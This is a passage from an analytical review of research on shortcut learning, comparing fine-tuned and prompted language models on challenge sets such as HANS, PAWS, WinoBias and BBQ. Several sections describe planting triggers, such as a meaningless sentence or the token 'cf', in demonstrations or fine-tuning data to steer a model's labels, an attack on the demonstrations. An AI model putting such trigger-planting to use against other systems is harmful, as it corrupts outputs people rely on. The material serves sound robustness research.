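| OPT-13B, RTE | 62 | 53 | 62 | 64 |
| OPT-13B, MNLI | 73 | 53 | 70 | 61 |
| OPT-30B, RTE | 62 | 61 | 63 | 59 |
| OPT-30B, MNLI | 71 | 57 | 65 | 57 |

With MNLI examples, prompted OPT-13B had a generalization gap of about 20 points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned version. The prompted model also had the larger gap at OPT-30B, where prompting did better on MNLI and no better on HANS. This is the opposite of what the GPT-3 comparison suggested. The exception is prompted OPT-30B with RTE examples, which did almost as well on HANS as on RTE. Someone who compared only that result with a small fine-tuned model would conclude that prompting is more robust.

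The prompted models were also inconsistent. With MNLI examples, only OPT-30B generalized well to HANS, and it did so in four of its ten runs. It averaged 57%, but its best run reached 72%. The runs differed only in which sixteen examples were in the prompt, so the conclusion from a single run would have depended heavily on the examples chosen. Since good results appeared only at the largest size, prompting might do better with a larger or more capable model than any Mosbach and colleagues tested.

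None of these HANS scores is high, which is good evidence that prompting did not make OPT robust. They are weaker evidence that its errors came from the shortcut, because each score averages both halves of the test, and guessing and following the shortcut can produce similar averages.

The paraphrase experiment was even less informative. Prompted OPT-30B averaged 42% on QQP, well below the 63% it would have got by always answering that the questions differ, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat 63%. When a model cannot do the ordinary task, its failure on PAWS is little evidence about whether it uses shortcuts.

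Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of models pretrained on identical data, and again chose checkpoints by their performance on ordinary data. Fine-tuning's advantage on HANS was not unique to OPT. With Pythia, it was 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and 6 points at 12 billion, though there was no difference at 2.8 billion.

They also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and freezes the original ones, and got very similar results to training all the weights. Adding a new output layer worked less well overall than having the model answer in text, which fits what Awadalla and colleagues found.

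### Choosing a checkpoint with the challenge set

Several of Mosbach and colleagues' plots show the fine-tuned checkpoints that scored best on HANS, the same challenge set used to evaluate them. This gives fine-tuning an advantage over the prompted models in the comparisons above, which used one fixed wording with no similar selection.

At 13 billion weights, fine-tuning is ahead whether the checkpoint is chosen by HANS scores or ordinary scores. At 30 billion, the result depends on that choice. Fine-tuning is 6 points ahead with RTE and 10 with MNLI using HANS scores, but 2 points behind with RTE and level with MNLI using ordinary scores. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperformed prompting for OPT-30B on both ordinary and challenge data. Their HANS results support this only when they chose the checkpoint by HANS scores, and their results on ordinary MNLI data contradict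 it, since prompting was ahead by 6 to 10 points.

The choice of checkpoint matters because a model's HANS accuracy can change sharply during training, and in-domain accuracy is a poor guide to these changes. In some runs, HANS accuracy fluctuated heavily or changed dramatically after about 75 updates. The last checkpoint usually did poorly on HANS after training on MNLI, but often did well after training on RTE. Some smaller models also had a checkpoint that generalized well. At 2.7 billion parameters, seven of the ten RTE runs contained a checkpoint that did at least as well on HANS as on RTE, but selecting by in-domain accuracy generally missed them.

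Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B on 128 examples and scored its checkpoints on 50 random pairs from the HANS challenge set. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full evaluation set, so 50 pairs were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones.

This is useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut and can write or collect 50 suitable pairs. But the comparison is still unequal, because only the fine-tuned model has benefited from those 50 labelled pairs in addition to its training examples. A fairer test would let the researcher use the same pairs to choose the prompt's wording or add them to the prompt as extra demonstrations.

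### When more data helps

Premise 1 of the argument for prompting is that fine-tuned models learn their shortcuts from narrow labelled data. If this were the only cause, more such data should make models rely more on shortcuts, as it did when Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Similarly, when Mosbach and colleagues trained their smallest models on more examples, accuracy rose on ordinary data but stayed low on HANS. But they found that larger models improved on both, even when they chose checkpoints using ordinary data, so the choice of checkpoint does not explain the improvement on HANS.

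So fine-tuning on the same narrow data can make one model rely more on the shortcut and another rely more on the intended feature. Mosbach and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Utama and colleagues to model size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million weights. This explanation is plausible, but RoBERTa also differs from OPT in its design and pretraining. Whichever difference is responsible, premise 1 is too strong as a general claim, because whether a model learns a shortcut from labelled data also depends on what the model is like before fine-tuning.

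### Replacing the demonstrations

Weber and colleagues found that prompting did much better than fine-tuning on some of the same datasets. They compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with LLaMA and Alpaca models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, each prompted with five demonstrations. They paired MNLI with HANS and ANLI, QQP with PAWS, and SQuAD with three harder or altered sets of reading-comprehension questions.

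To measure robustness, the researchers rescaled the scores to account for random guessing, plotted each model's challenge score against its ordinary score, and fitted a straight line through zero. A slope of 1 means models do as well on challenge data as on ordinary data, while 0.5 means they lose half their accuracy above chance. The slopes for prompted models were significantly closer to 1, and instruction-tuned models did slightly better than the others. The prompted models were weaker overall, but the slope partly allows for this because it depends on the proportion of accuracy a model keeps, not the number of points it loses.

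A lower score on challenge data could simply mean that the questions are harder. Weber and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the challenge questions the same but varied the examples the models learned from. These came either from the ordinary dataset, where the shortcut usually works, or from the challenge data, where it does not. Fine-tuned models did much worse on the challenge questions when trained only on ordinary data than when trained on a mix of one challenge example to every four ordinary ones. For prompted models, the source of the demonstrations had no significant effect (p = 0.72), but model size and instruction tuning did.

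This supports premise 2, that a handful of demonstrations is too little to teach a model a shortcut, because the demonstrations changed while the prompted models stayed the same. But the test was weak for HANS, because complete overlap is so rare in MNLI that only about 3% of random five-pair prompts would include an example. The statistical test also pools different datasets, so it could miss an effect that occurs on only one of them.

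Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the two methods was unequal in other ways. The prompted models were far larger, and they saw five examples while the fine-tuned models saw thousands. Annotators had also written some of the challenge data to make models like the fine-tuned ones fail. Weber and colleagues wanted to show effects that matter in practice, and they refer readers to Mosbach and colleagues for a fair comparison. The two studies are compatible, since Mosbach and colleagues also found that small fine-tuned models did poorly on HANS.

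### Learning an artificial grammar

Ghosh and colleagues replaced natural language with artificial grammars, partly because models may have seen public datasets such as MNLI during pretraining. Each grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. In one, the symbols are the digits 1 to 9, and a certain part of the string can be either "1 2 3" or "3 1". Larger parts combine these pieces in a limited number of orders. The models saw only example strings, with no instructions.

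The comparison covered 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Both methods used the same strings. Fine-tuning made up to fifty passes over them, and prompting repeated them up to sixteen times in the prompt. Each method's result came from its best pass or best number of repetitions. This equalizes the data and, to some extent, the effort, but the comparison did not include a wide search for good fine-tuning settings or any instruction-tuned models.

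Ghosh and colleagues measure whether a model finds grammatical strings more probable than ungrammatical ones, which they made by adding, deleting or replacing a single symbol in a grammatical string. A score of 1 means the model separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. They prefer this to comparing the probabilities of correct strings alone, because fine-tuning and prompting can change those probabilities for reasons unrelated to grammar. They also fault Mosbach and colleagues for using a measure that is not comparable across methods. That objection seems weak, because Mosbach and colleagues also compared right answers with wrong ones, by checking whether "Yes" or "No" was more probable.

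On new strings from the same grammar, fine-tuning was usually better, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99, for instance after 512 strings. Prompted models varied much more, with family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen with up to 32 strings. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in only a few models, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and did worst with those that were rare in pretraining.

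Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the new versions. Fine-tuning had done better than prompting on the original grammar, but the two methods did about equally well on the altered ones. Both generalized well only to the grammar with a single changed rule.

This experiment tests changed rules, not shortcuts. One change replaced "1 2 3" with "1 3 2", which the original grammar does not allow there, so a model that had learned that grammar perfectly would reject it. A low score on an altered grammar therefore does not show that a model learned the wrong feature. On HANS, by contrast, the task stays the same, and a model that has learned entailment should get the new pairs right. A test for shortcuts would need training strings that fit both the grammar and some simpler rule, and test strings that fit only one of them.

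They also compared the methods on MNLI, where fine-tuning did better both on the genres the examples came from and on other genres. This is consistent with Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can generalize well, but it doesn't test the overlap shortcut either, because pairs from a new genre can have the same link between shared words and entailment as the training pairs.

### Drawing conclusions from new facts

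Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models generalized more flexibly from prompting than from fine-tuning on the same data. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of new facts or put the whole set in its prompt, though for the largest datasets the prompt included only an eighth of the documents. Most of the facts used invented words so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining. The test questions required conclusions that the data did not state directly.

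| Generalization tested | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a description | Name a fictional celebrity from a description, after seeing the name first in training | Prompting almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Reversing a comparison | Infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompting ahead by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | Infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp | Prompting well ahead |
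| New categories | Infer the properties of a category when told only which larger category it belongs to | Very little advantage for prompting |
| New combinations | Apply an invented mathematical procedure to combinations of expressions not seen together | Prompting ahead with few examples, while fine-tuning improved with more |

Some of these failures resemble shortcut learning. In the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers during training, regardless of the description. It did better than chance on syllogisms, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because simple associations between words give the right answer for some forms of argument. But they did not test whether the model followed a shortcut or an intended feature when the two conflicted.

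The advantage also depended on the model and the fine-tuning data. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model rephrase the training facts and draw inferences from them, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this expanded data worked much better and often beat prompting. So the fine-tuned model could learn the conclusions, but it often needed training data that stated them.

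These results are consistent with those on HANS, because the tasks use training examples differently. To reverse a statement or complete a syllogism, the model needs particular facts from the training data. If those facts are in the prompt, it can refer to them while answering. After fine-tuning, it has to recover them from its weights, where it may have learned a statement in only one direction. On HANS, each pair of sentences contains all the facts needed to label it, so the training examples only show the model how to label pairs. A fine-tuned model could therefore apply a sound labelling rule and still be unable to reverse a fact it learned through fine-tuning.

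The ability to learn from a prompt also varies a lot between models. It was weak in most of the OPT models and varied widely among the models that learned artificial grammars. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, it was weaker in the smaller Gemini model. Even a comparison that uses the same model for both methods can favour one of them if that model is poor, or unusually good, at learning from prompts.

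### Shortcuts planted in recent fine-tuning data

Mosbach and colleagues showed that fine-tuning does not always make a model rely on a shortcut, but more recent experiments show that it still can. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in training data for answering questions about a passage, solving arithmetic problems, and writing text under constraints. They used instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data.

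They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, and is the closest to the fine-tuning described so far. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on answers marked as desirable or undesirable. They tested 162 trained models, one for each combination of three models, nine datasets, two levels of contamination and three methods. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the three model sizes, at 10% and then 90% contamination.

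| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions: the chosen reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Passage questions: the answer is never near the start of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passage questions: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic: right solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
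| Arithmetic: answers are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

After SFT on data in which 90% of the chosen replies were "no answer", the models answered only about one question in nine correctly. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell the most, from 47.2% to 7.0%, so greater size did not help. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 behaved similarly after only eight neutral demonstrations.

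Other patterns had little effect on accuracy, but the models may still have learned them. A model that has learned to include the word "the" in every arithmetic solution can still get the arithmetic right, and Shuieh and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not how often they contained the planted feature. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because SFT made three passes through the data and changed the weights faster, while DPO and KTO made only one pass. Some of the apparent robustness of DPO and KTO could come from less training. The study included no prompted version of any test, so it supports the claim that fine-tuning can teach shortcuts but doesn't show that prompting would avoid them.

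*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a more direct test that plants a feature in the input. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the sentiment of reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had one of the two highest ratings. They added tags to the prompts to make this correlation easier to learn. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower ratings instead. The model did worse on this data than one fine-tuned without the correlation, which shows that it had learned to associate ambiance with high ratings.

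The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with an added instruction telling the model to rely on the correlation. They left this instruction out at test time, and the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. The correlation in the training data was as strong as before, so what the model learned from it depended partly on the prompt that accompanied the examples.

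## Shortcuts learned from the examples in the prompt

The comparisons on HANS and PAWS were a weak test of premise 2, that a handful of demonstrations is too little to teach a model a shortcut, because random demonstrations rarely display the overlap shortcut. A more direct test plants a shortcut in the prompt and checks whether the model follows it. In late 2024, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* reported that a growing number of studies had found language models susceptible to shortcuts. The experiments below show that a few demonstrations can be enough to teach one, although GPT-4 ignored some planted shortcuts completely.

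### Planting a meaningless word

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a trigger, a word or sentence with no bearing on the task. In most of their tests, the task was to label a review as positive or negative. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", and a label, such as "positive".
2. Put four labelled reviews in the prompt and add the trigger to the end of each positive one. Both the meaning of a review and the trigger now predict the label.
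3. Add the trigger to the end of negative test reviews, so that the meaning points to one label and the trigger to the other.
4. Measure how far accuracy on these reviews falls below the model's accuracy with an ordinary prompt and ordinary test data.

They tested two GPT-2 models from 2019 and four OPT models from 2022, and averaged each result over the ten prompts that worked best on ordinary data.

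On SST2, a set of film reviews, OPT-13B's accuracy fell from 96.03% with ordinary prompts to 75.40% when the trigger was a common word and 62.31% when it was a sentence. It therefore still followed the meaning of the altered reviews more often than the trigger. On MR, another set of film reviews, the word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%. All the altered test reviews have the same correct label, so GPT2-large must have given the trigger's label to about 78% of them.

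A model can apparently learn the trigger without being able to do the task. GPT2-base, the smallest model, scored 52.38% on the product reviews in CR, close to guessing. With the sentence trigger, its accuracy fell to about 10%.

### Ruling out a change of meaning

The trigger sentence might lower accuracy just by making a review harder to interpret, so Tang and colleagues also tested it in only one part of the prompt at a time. When they added it to the demonstrations but not to the test reviews, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in every case but one, where it rose by 6.4 points. When they added it to the test reviews but not to the demonstrations, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large falls occurred only when the trigger was in both places, as expected if the model had learned the association from the prompt.

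One remaining possible explanation is that triggers in the prompt make a model favour "positive" for every review, which would raise accuracy on positive reviews and lower it on negative ones. The first check could miss this because it used test data with both labels. But Tang and colleagues also masked words in the prompt one at a time and measured the effect on the model's answers. The trigger was among the most influential words, which suggests that the model was using it.

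### One example can be enough

In a test with eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them did more harm than a trigger in all four with the chosen label. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2. The harm also generally shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight, whereas the premise suggests it would grow. It was greatest with two demonstrations for the three smaller OPT models and with four for OPT-13B.

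Triggers at the end of a review did the most harm, and those at random positions did the least. Models also used less artificial triggers as shortcuts, such as writing style when the positive reviews were in Shakespearean or biblical English. Choosing better demonstrations did not prevent the effect.

### Are larger models more susceptible?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in their prompts. Their results for the OPT models are less clear. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost. OLID contains social media posts labelled as offensive or not. The averages are calculated from the other rows.

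| Trigger and dataset | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, SST2 | 5.75 | 0.82 | 8.51 | 20.63 |
| Word, MR | 16.22 | 13.65 | 12.54 | 15.57 |
| Word, CR | 7.78 | 3.77 | 5.39 | 24.39 |
| Word, OLID | 5.43 | 3.45 | 11.23 | 15.17 |
| Word, average | 8.8 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Sentence, SST2 | 21.83 | 27.36 | 23.61 | 33.72 |
| Sentence, MR | 17.48 | 17.39 | 20.07 | 31.15 |
| Sentence, CR | 49.76 | 58.56 | 49.19 | 34.58 |
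| Sentence, OLID | 29.23 | 20.22 | 25.13 | 32.18 |
| Sentence, average | 29.6 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

OPT-13B lost the most in six of the eight tests, but no test showed a loss that grew with every increase in model size. With the word trigger, the evidence that size matters comes mainly from the jump in loss at 13 billion parameters. With the sentence trigger, the average loss hardly changes with size. On CR, OPT-2.7B lost 58.56 points with the sentence trigger, while OPT-13B lost only 34.58.

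The GPT-2 results do not help much. GPT2-large's accuracy fell far more than GPT2-base's on the film reviews, but GPT2-base was already at chance there, so its accuracy had little room to fall. GPT2-large also lost more accuracy on those reviews than any of the OPT models, all of which are larger.

Tang and colleagues also tested information extraction, where the model copies a particular item from a text. In one version, the demonstrations had a trigger on both sides of a film director's name, and the test texts had it on both sides of an actor's name. With a word trigger, OPT-1.3B lost 15.60 points and OPT-13B lost 6.60. Tang and colleagues claim that larger models are more susceptible on this task too, but in their OPT results the larger models were mostly less susceptible.

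### Length as a shortcut

Real datasets rarely have a stray word attached to one label, but examples with different labels often differ in length, as they do in MNLI. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, exaggerated this difference by filling each prompt with the eight longest examples of one label and the eight shortest of the other. They then split the test data into six groups by length. A model that has learned the shortcut should do better on short inputs for the label with short demonstrations, and better on long inputs for the label with long ones.

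This pattern appeared in five models with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on data that included HANS and PAWS. Fine-tuning the same models on 200 examples chosen in the same way also taught them the shortcut. On HANS, Llama 3 showed a bias even when the labels differed by only about three tokens on average.

The bias generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew as Schoch and Ji added more, up to 32, even though the average difference in length was smaller in longer prompts. This is the opposite of the result for triggers, possibly because a repeated sentence stands out immediately, while a difference in length can only be detected by comparing several examples. If so, premise 2 is more plausible for subtle features and very short prompts. Model size had no consistent effect in OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

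Schoch and Ji also found that a prompt could override a shortcut learned in fine-tuning. They gave sixteen demonstrations to a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned a length bias this way. Random demonstrations counteracted the bias, but demonstrations with the opposite relation between length and label taught the model the opposite bias.

### Stereotyped answers in the demonstrations

Si and colleagues varied the social stereotypes in the prompts they gave code-davinci-002, the 2022 version of GPT-3 that they had tested on HANS. One dataset was WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence about people with different occupations. The correct answer matches a gender stereotype in half the sentences and contradicts one in the rest. The "easy" sentences can be answered from grammar alone, while the "hard" ones require knowledge of the world.

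Every prompt had sixteen demonstrations, all with correct answers. The table gives accuracy on the hard sentences in per cent and the shortcut gap in percentage points.

| Demonstrations | Stereotype right | Stereotype wrong | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| Hard, all match the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| Hard, all contradict it | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |
| Easy, all match the stereotype | 87.6 | 59.5 | 28.1 |
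| Easy, all contradict it | 85.5 | 68.2 | 17.3 |

Replacing hard demonstrations that match the stereotype with hard ones that contradict it changed the gap by 81 points. The model and the number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the prompt must have caused the difference. With easy demonstrations, the same replacement changed the gap by only 11 points. On easy test sentences, GPT-3 was right at least 98.7% of the time after either set of easy demonstrations. GPT-3 seems to have relied on grammar when that was enough, and to have picked up the stereotype or its reverse when the intended feature was harder to use.

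On BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes, Si and colleagues tried both neutral demonstrations and ones that answered ambiguous questions with the stereotyped option, although the correct answer was that the passage did not give enough information. With the stereotyped demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell to 2.6%, compared with 60.5% without demonstrations. Its bias score rose from 3.7 to 24.7, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 100 means always following the stereotype.

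Demonstrations that always contradicted the stereotype had almost the same effect, with an accuracy of 2.5% and a bias score of 23.6. Si and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 picks up the bias in its demonstrations. But if it had learned to contradict stereotypes, the score should have fallen below zero. A better explanation is that both prompts taught it the shortcut of avoiding the neutral option, and that a preference it already had then determined which person it named.

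### Planting the HANS shortcuts

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes a test that puts grammatical shortcuts from HANS in the prompt. For each of six constructions, such as passives and relative clauses, it uses two kinds of prompts, each with sixteen demonstrations. In one kind, eight HANS pairs with the construction are all entailments, and eight SNLI pairs are all non-entailments. The other kind reverses the labels, so the construction is paired with non-entailment.

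Each construction's test set had 1,000 entailments and 1,000 non-entailments, all containing the construction, so a model that followed the planted pattern would score 50%.

GPT-4 did not pick up the shortcut on four of the six constructions. With either kind of prompt, its accuracy on entailments and its accuracy on non-entailments differed by at most one point. GPT-3.5 was less consistent. For one type of relative clause, the difference averaged 23 points when the demonstrations paired the construction with entailment, up from 10 with no demonstrations.

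Both models had trouble with clauses that follow a verb. "The lawyer knew that the actor slept" entails "The actor slept", but "The lawyer believed that the actor slept" does not. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the difference between the two halves of the test in brackets.

| Model | No demonstrations | Construction goes with entailment | Construction goes with non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
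| GPT-3.5 | 59 (81) | 56 (86) | 78 (30) |
| GPT-4 | 58 (84) | 67 (66) | 51 (98) |

When the construction was paired with non-entailment in the demonstrations, GPT-4 gave nearly every pair the same answer. The same kind of prompt helped GPT-3.5. Both models already had a large difference without demonstrations, so the planted pattern was not the original source of the problem.

GPT-4's success on the other constructions shows that a perfect correlation in the prompt does not always mislead a model. However, HANS has been public since 2019, and OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. If the training data included HANS, that exposure may explain why GPT-4 did not follow the planted correlation.

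### Is following the pattern a mistake?

A person who sees the same odd sentence after every positive review, and after no negative one, might reasonably think the sentence is supposed to matter. The demonstrations are ambiguous because sentiment and the presence of this trigger sentence explain the labels equally well. On this view, a model that follows the trigger has made a sensible guess about what the user wants.

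Another experiment in *DecodingTrust* shows where this objection is most convincing. The researchers took sixteen negative reviews, added the meaningless token "cf" to eight of them and relabelled those eight as positive, so that only the token separated the two labels. GPT-4 then labelled 89% of test reviews containing the token as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 still got 95% of ordinary reviews right. The paper counts this as a vulnerability, which it is if an attacker can write the demonstrations, but GPT-4 had correctly inferred the rule that the examples in its prompt followed.

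GPT-4 also followed such a rule more reliably when the prompt stated it in words. In a version of the experiment with a weaker pattern, adding a description of the trigger raised the success rate from 11% to 100%. GPT-4 is more susceptible, seemingly because it is better at following instructions and examples.

The objection is weaker against Tang and colleagues, who left the labels correct. One of their prompt formats put the word "Sentiment" before each label, which identifies the task, and the effect was similar across formats. When only one demonstration in eight contained the trigger, only sentiment could account for all the positive labels, so following the trigger is harder to defend as a guess about what the user wanted.

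The objection also applies to the length experiments, because every biased demonstration fit the length rule. But few users would want a model to use length to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to WinoBias and BBQ, because their questions have right answers whatever the demonstrations suggest. A user who asks whom a pronoun refers to doesn't want the most stereotyped occupation, and a user who asks about something the passage states doesn't want to be told that it "cannot be determined". The same is true of the HANS test in *DecodingTrust*, since entailment does not depend on which constructions appear in the prompt.

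Si and colleagues also tested whether clearer instructions would help, keeping the stereotyped BBQ demonstrations but telling GPT-3 to treat people equally and to choose the unknown option when it lacked information. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, and the bias score fell from 24.7 to 1.9. But accuracy on questions the passage answered fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. The instruction gave no reason to refuse those questions, so uncertainty about what the user wanted can't explain all of GPT-3's errors.

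The cleanest design includes demonstrations that contradict the shortcut, so that only the intended rule fits every demonstration. The balanced WinoBias prompts used this design, and the gap was 8.1 points when the demonstrations were in random order. It rose to 13.2 points when all the sentences that matched the stereotype came last, and to 21.0 when all those that contradicted it came last. The order of the examples gives no information about the task, so a sensible inference about what the user wants should not depend on it.

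### Prompts with up to a hundred demonstrations

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) provides evidence that models use demonstrations for more than recognizing a familiar task, which makes Premise 2 less plausible. De Wynter gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 up to 100 demonstrations of nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros. Replacing the task description with random words hurt performance badly when there were few demonstrations but much less when there were many, so the models must have learned a good deal about the tasks from the examples. Average accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations.

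The study also found that accuracy fell as the test data became less like the demonstrations. With chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps, the average decline was over three times as steep as with demonstrations alone, though it varied widely between tasks. De Wynter attributes this to too much focus on spurious features, partly because the decline was gentler when the labels were random.

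That inference is weak. A model given random labels has no rule to learn and little accuracy to lose, so its results should change fairly little anyway. The study did not plant a particular shortcut or check whether the models' errors matched one, and some of the unfamiliar test data differed in ways that could make it harder, such as maze size. The study shows that prompted models can be sensitive to differences between their demonstrations and the test, but not that shortcuts are the reason. It also excluded reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

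### Related tests on models from 2025 and 2026

The planted-trigger results come from models several generations old. Two papers from 2026 test newer models on related problems, but neither repeats that experiment.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, to choose a teammate from one of two animal communities. The prompt described 18 good and 8 bad actions by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad by members of the other. The proportion of good actions was the same in both, but GPT-5.2 chose the community with fewer described actions 12% of the time, compared with 46% for people. The researchers concluded that models link good behaviour to the community with more described actions, although the evidence does not support that link.

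However, a preference for the larger group is not clearly irrational, because there is more evidence about it. Someone who initially thought every rate of good behaviour equally likely would estimate the rate at 67.9% for the larger group and 66.7% for the smaller one. A follow-up provides better evidence. The smaller group had a slightly higher proportion of good actions, but GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time. This suggests that in newer models the amount of text about each group, a superficial feature of the prompt, can outweigh the proportions. But the prompt contained no labelled demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test whether models learn shortcuts from them.

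*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) is closer to in-context learning. It tests agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) that have a memory of earlier tasks. The system retrieves relevant memories and puts them in the prompt, where they act somewhat like demonstrations. For example, memories of heating food often mention a microwave, and an agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one.

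Memory made the agents better at their tasks but also more likely to act on spurious patterns. With one memory system, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on simulated household tasks rose from 51.9% to 76.3%, while its rate of reliance on one type of spurious pattern rose from 10.6% to 39.5%. Some increase is unavoidable, because an agent with no memories can't be misled by them. But the researchers also developed a way to adjust how the system stores and retrieves memories, which consistently reduced reliance on spurious patterns without lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks. The agents therefore did not need those patterns to benefit from memory.

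## Which rule a model chooses when the examples fit two

GPT-4 ignored most of the grammatical shortcuts that *DecodingTrust* put in its prompts, while GPT2-large followed a stray word added to film reviews. Both sets of demonstrations fit two rules, and the labels gave no basis for choosing between them. The choice depends on the model's feature preference, which is its tendency to follow one rule rather than another when the examples fit both.

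The fewer demonstrations a prompt contains, the more likely they are to fit both rules. Only 261 of MNLI's nearly 400,000 training pairs break the rule "same words, therefore entailed", so a random sample of sixteen has about a 1% chance of including one. It would take a sample of about 1,500 pairs to expect one exception. So even if premise 2 is true and a handful of demonstrations can't teach a model a shortcut, a handful is also too few to correct a model that already favours it.

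### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule makes this argument precise. Suppose a learner considers only two rules for labelling sentence pairs: the word-overlap shortcut $S$ and the intended rule $I$. After the learner sees the demonstrations $D$,

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(I \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid I)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which measure how much the learner favours the shortcut after seeing the demonstrations. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which measure the same preference before the demonstrations. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the labels are under each rule.

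Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, and the learner's model assumes that one label in ten is wrong. In the first example, "The president and the doctor slept" and "The doctor slept" are labelled entailment. Both rules give this label a probability of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The pair "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", labelled non-entailment, is a counterexample to the shortcut. The intended rule gives this label a probability of 0.9 and the shortcut gives it 0.1, so the example divides the odds by 9.

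| Demonstrations | Odds for the shortcut | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 16 ambiguous | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 ambiguous | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 16 ambiguous, 1 counterexample | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 16 ambiguous, 2 counterexamples | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 16 ambiguous, 3 counterexamples | 0.03 to 1 | 3% |

The choice here depends on the number of counterexamples, regardless of their share of the prompt. If the learner always gives the more probable label, it follows the shortcut on every test pair after one counterexample and on none after two, so a small change to the prompt can reverse its behaviour.

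The number of counterexamples needed depends on the prior odds and the expected label error rate, $\epsilon$. Each counterexample divides the odds by $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1%, one counterexample overturns odds of 20 to 1, while at 30% it takes four. Overturning odds of 1,000 to 1 at an error rate of 10% also takes four.

### In-context learning as inference about the task

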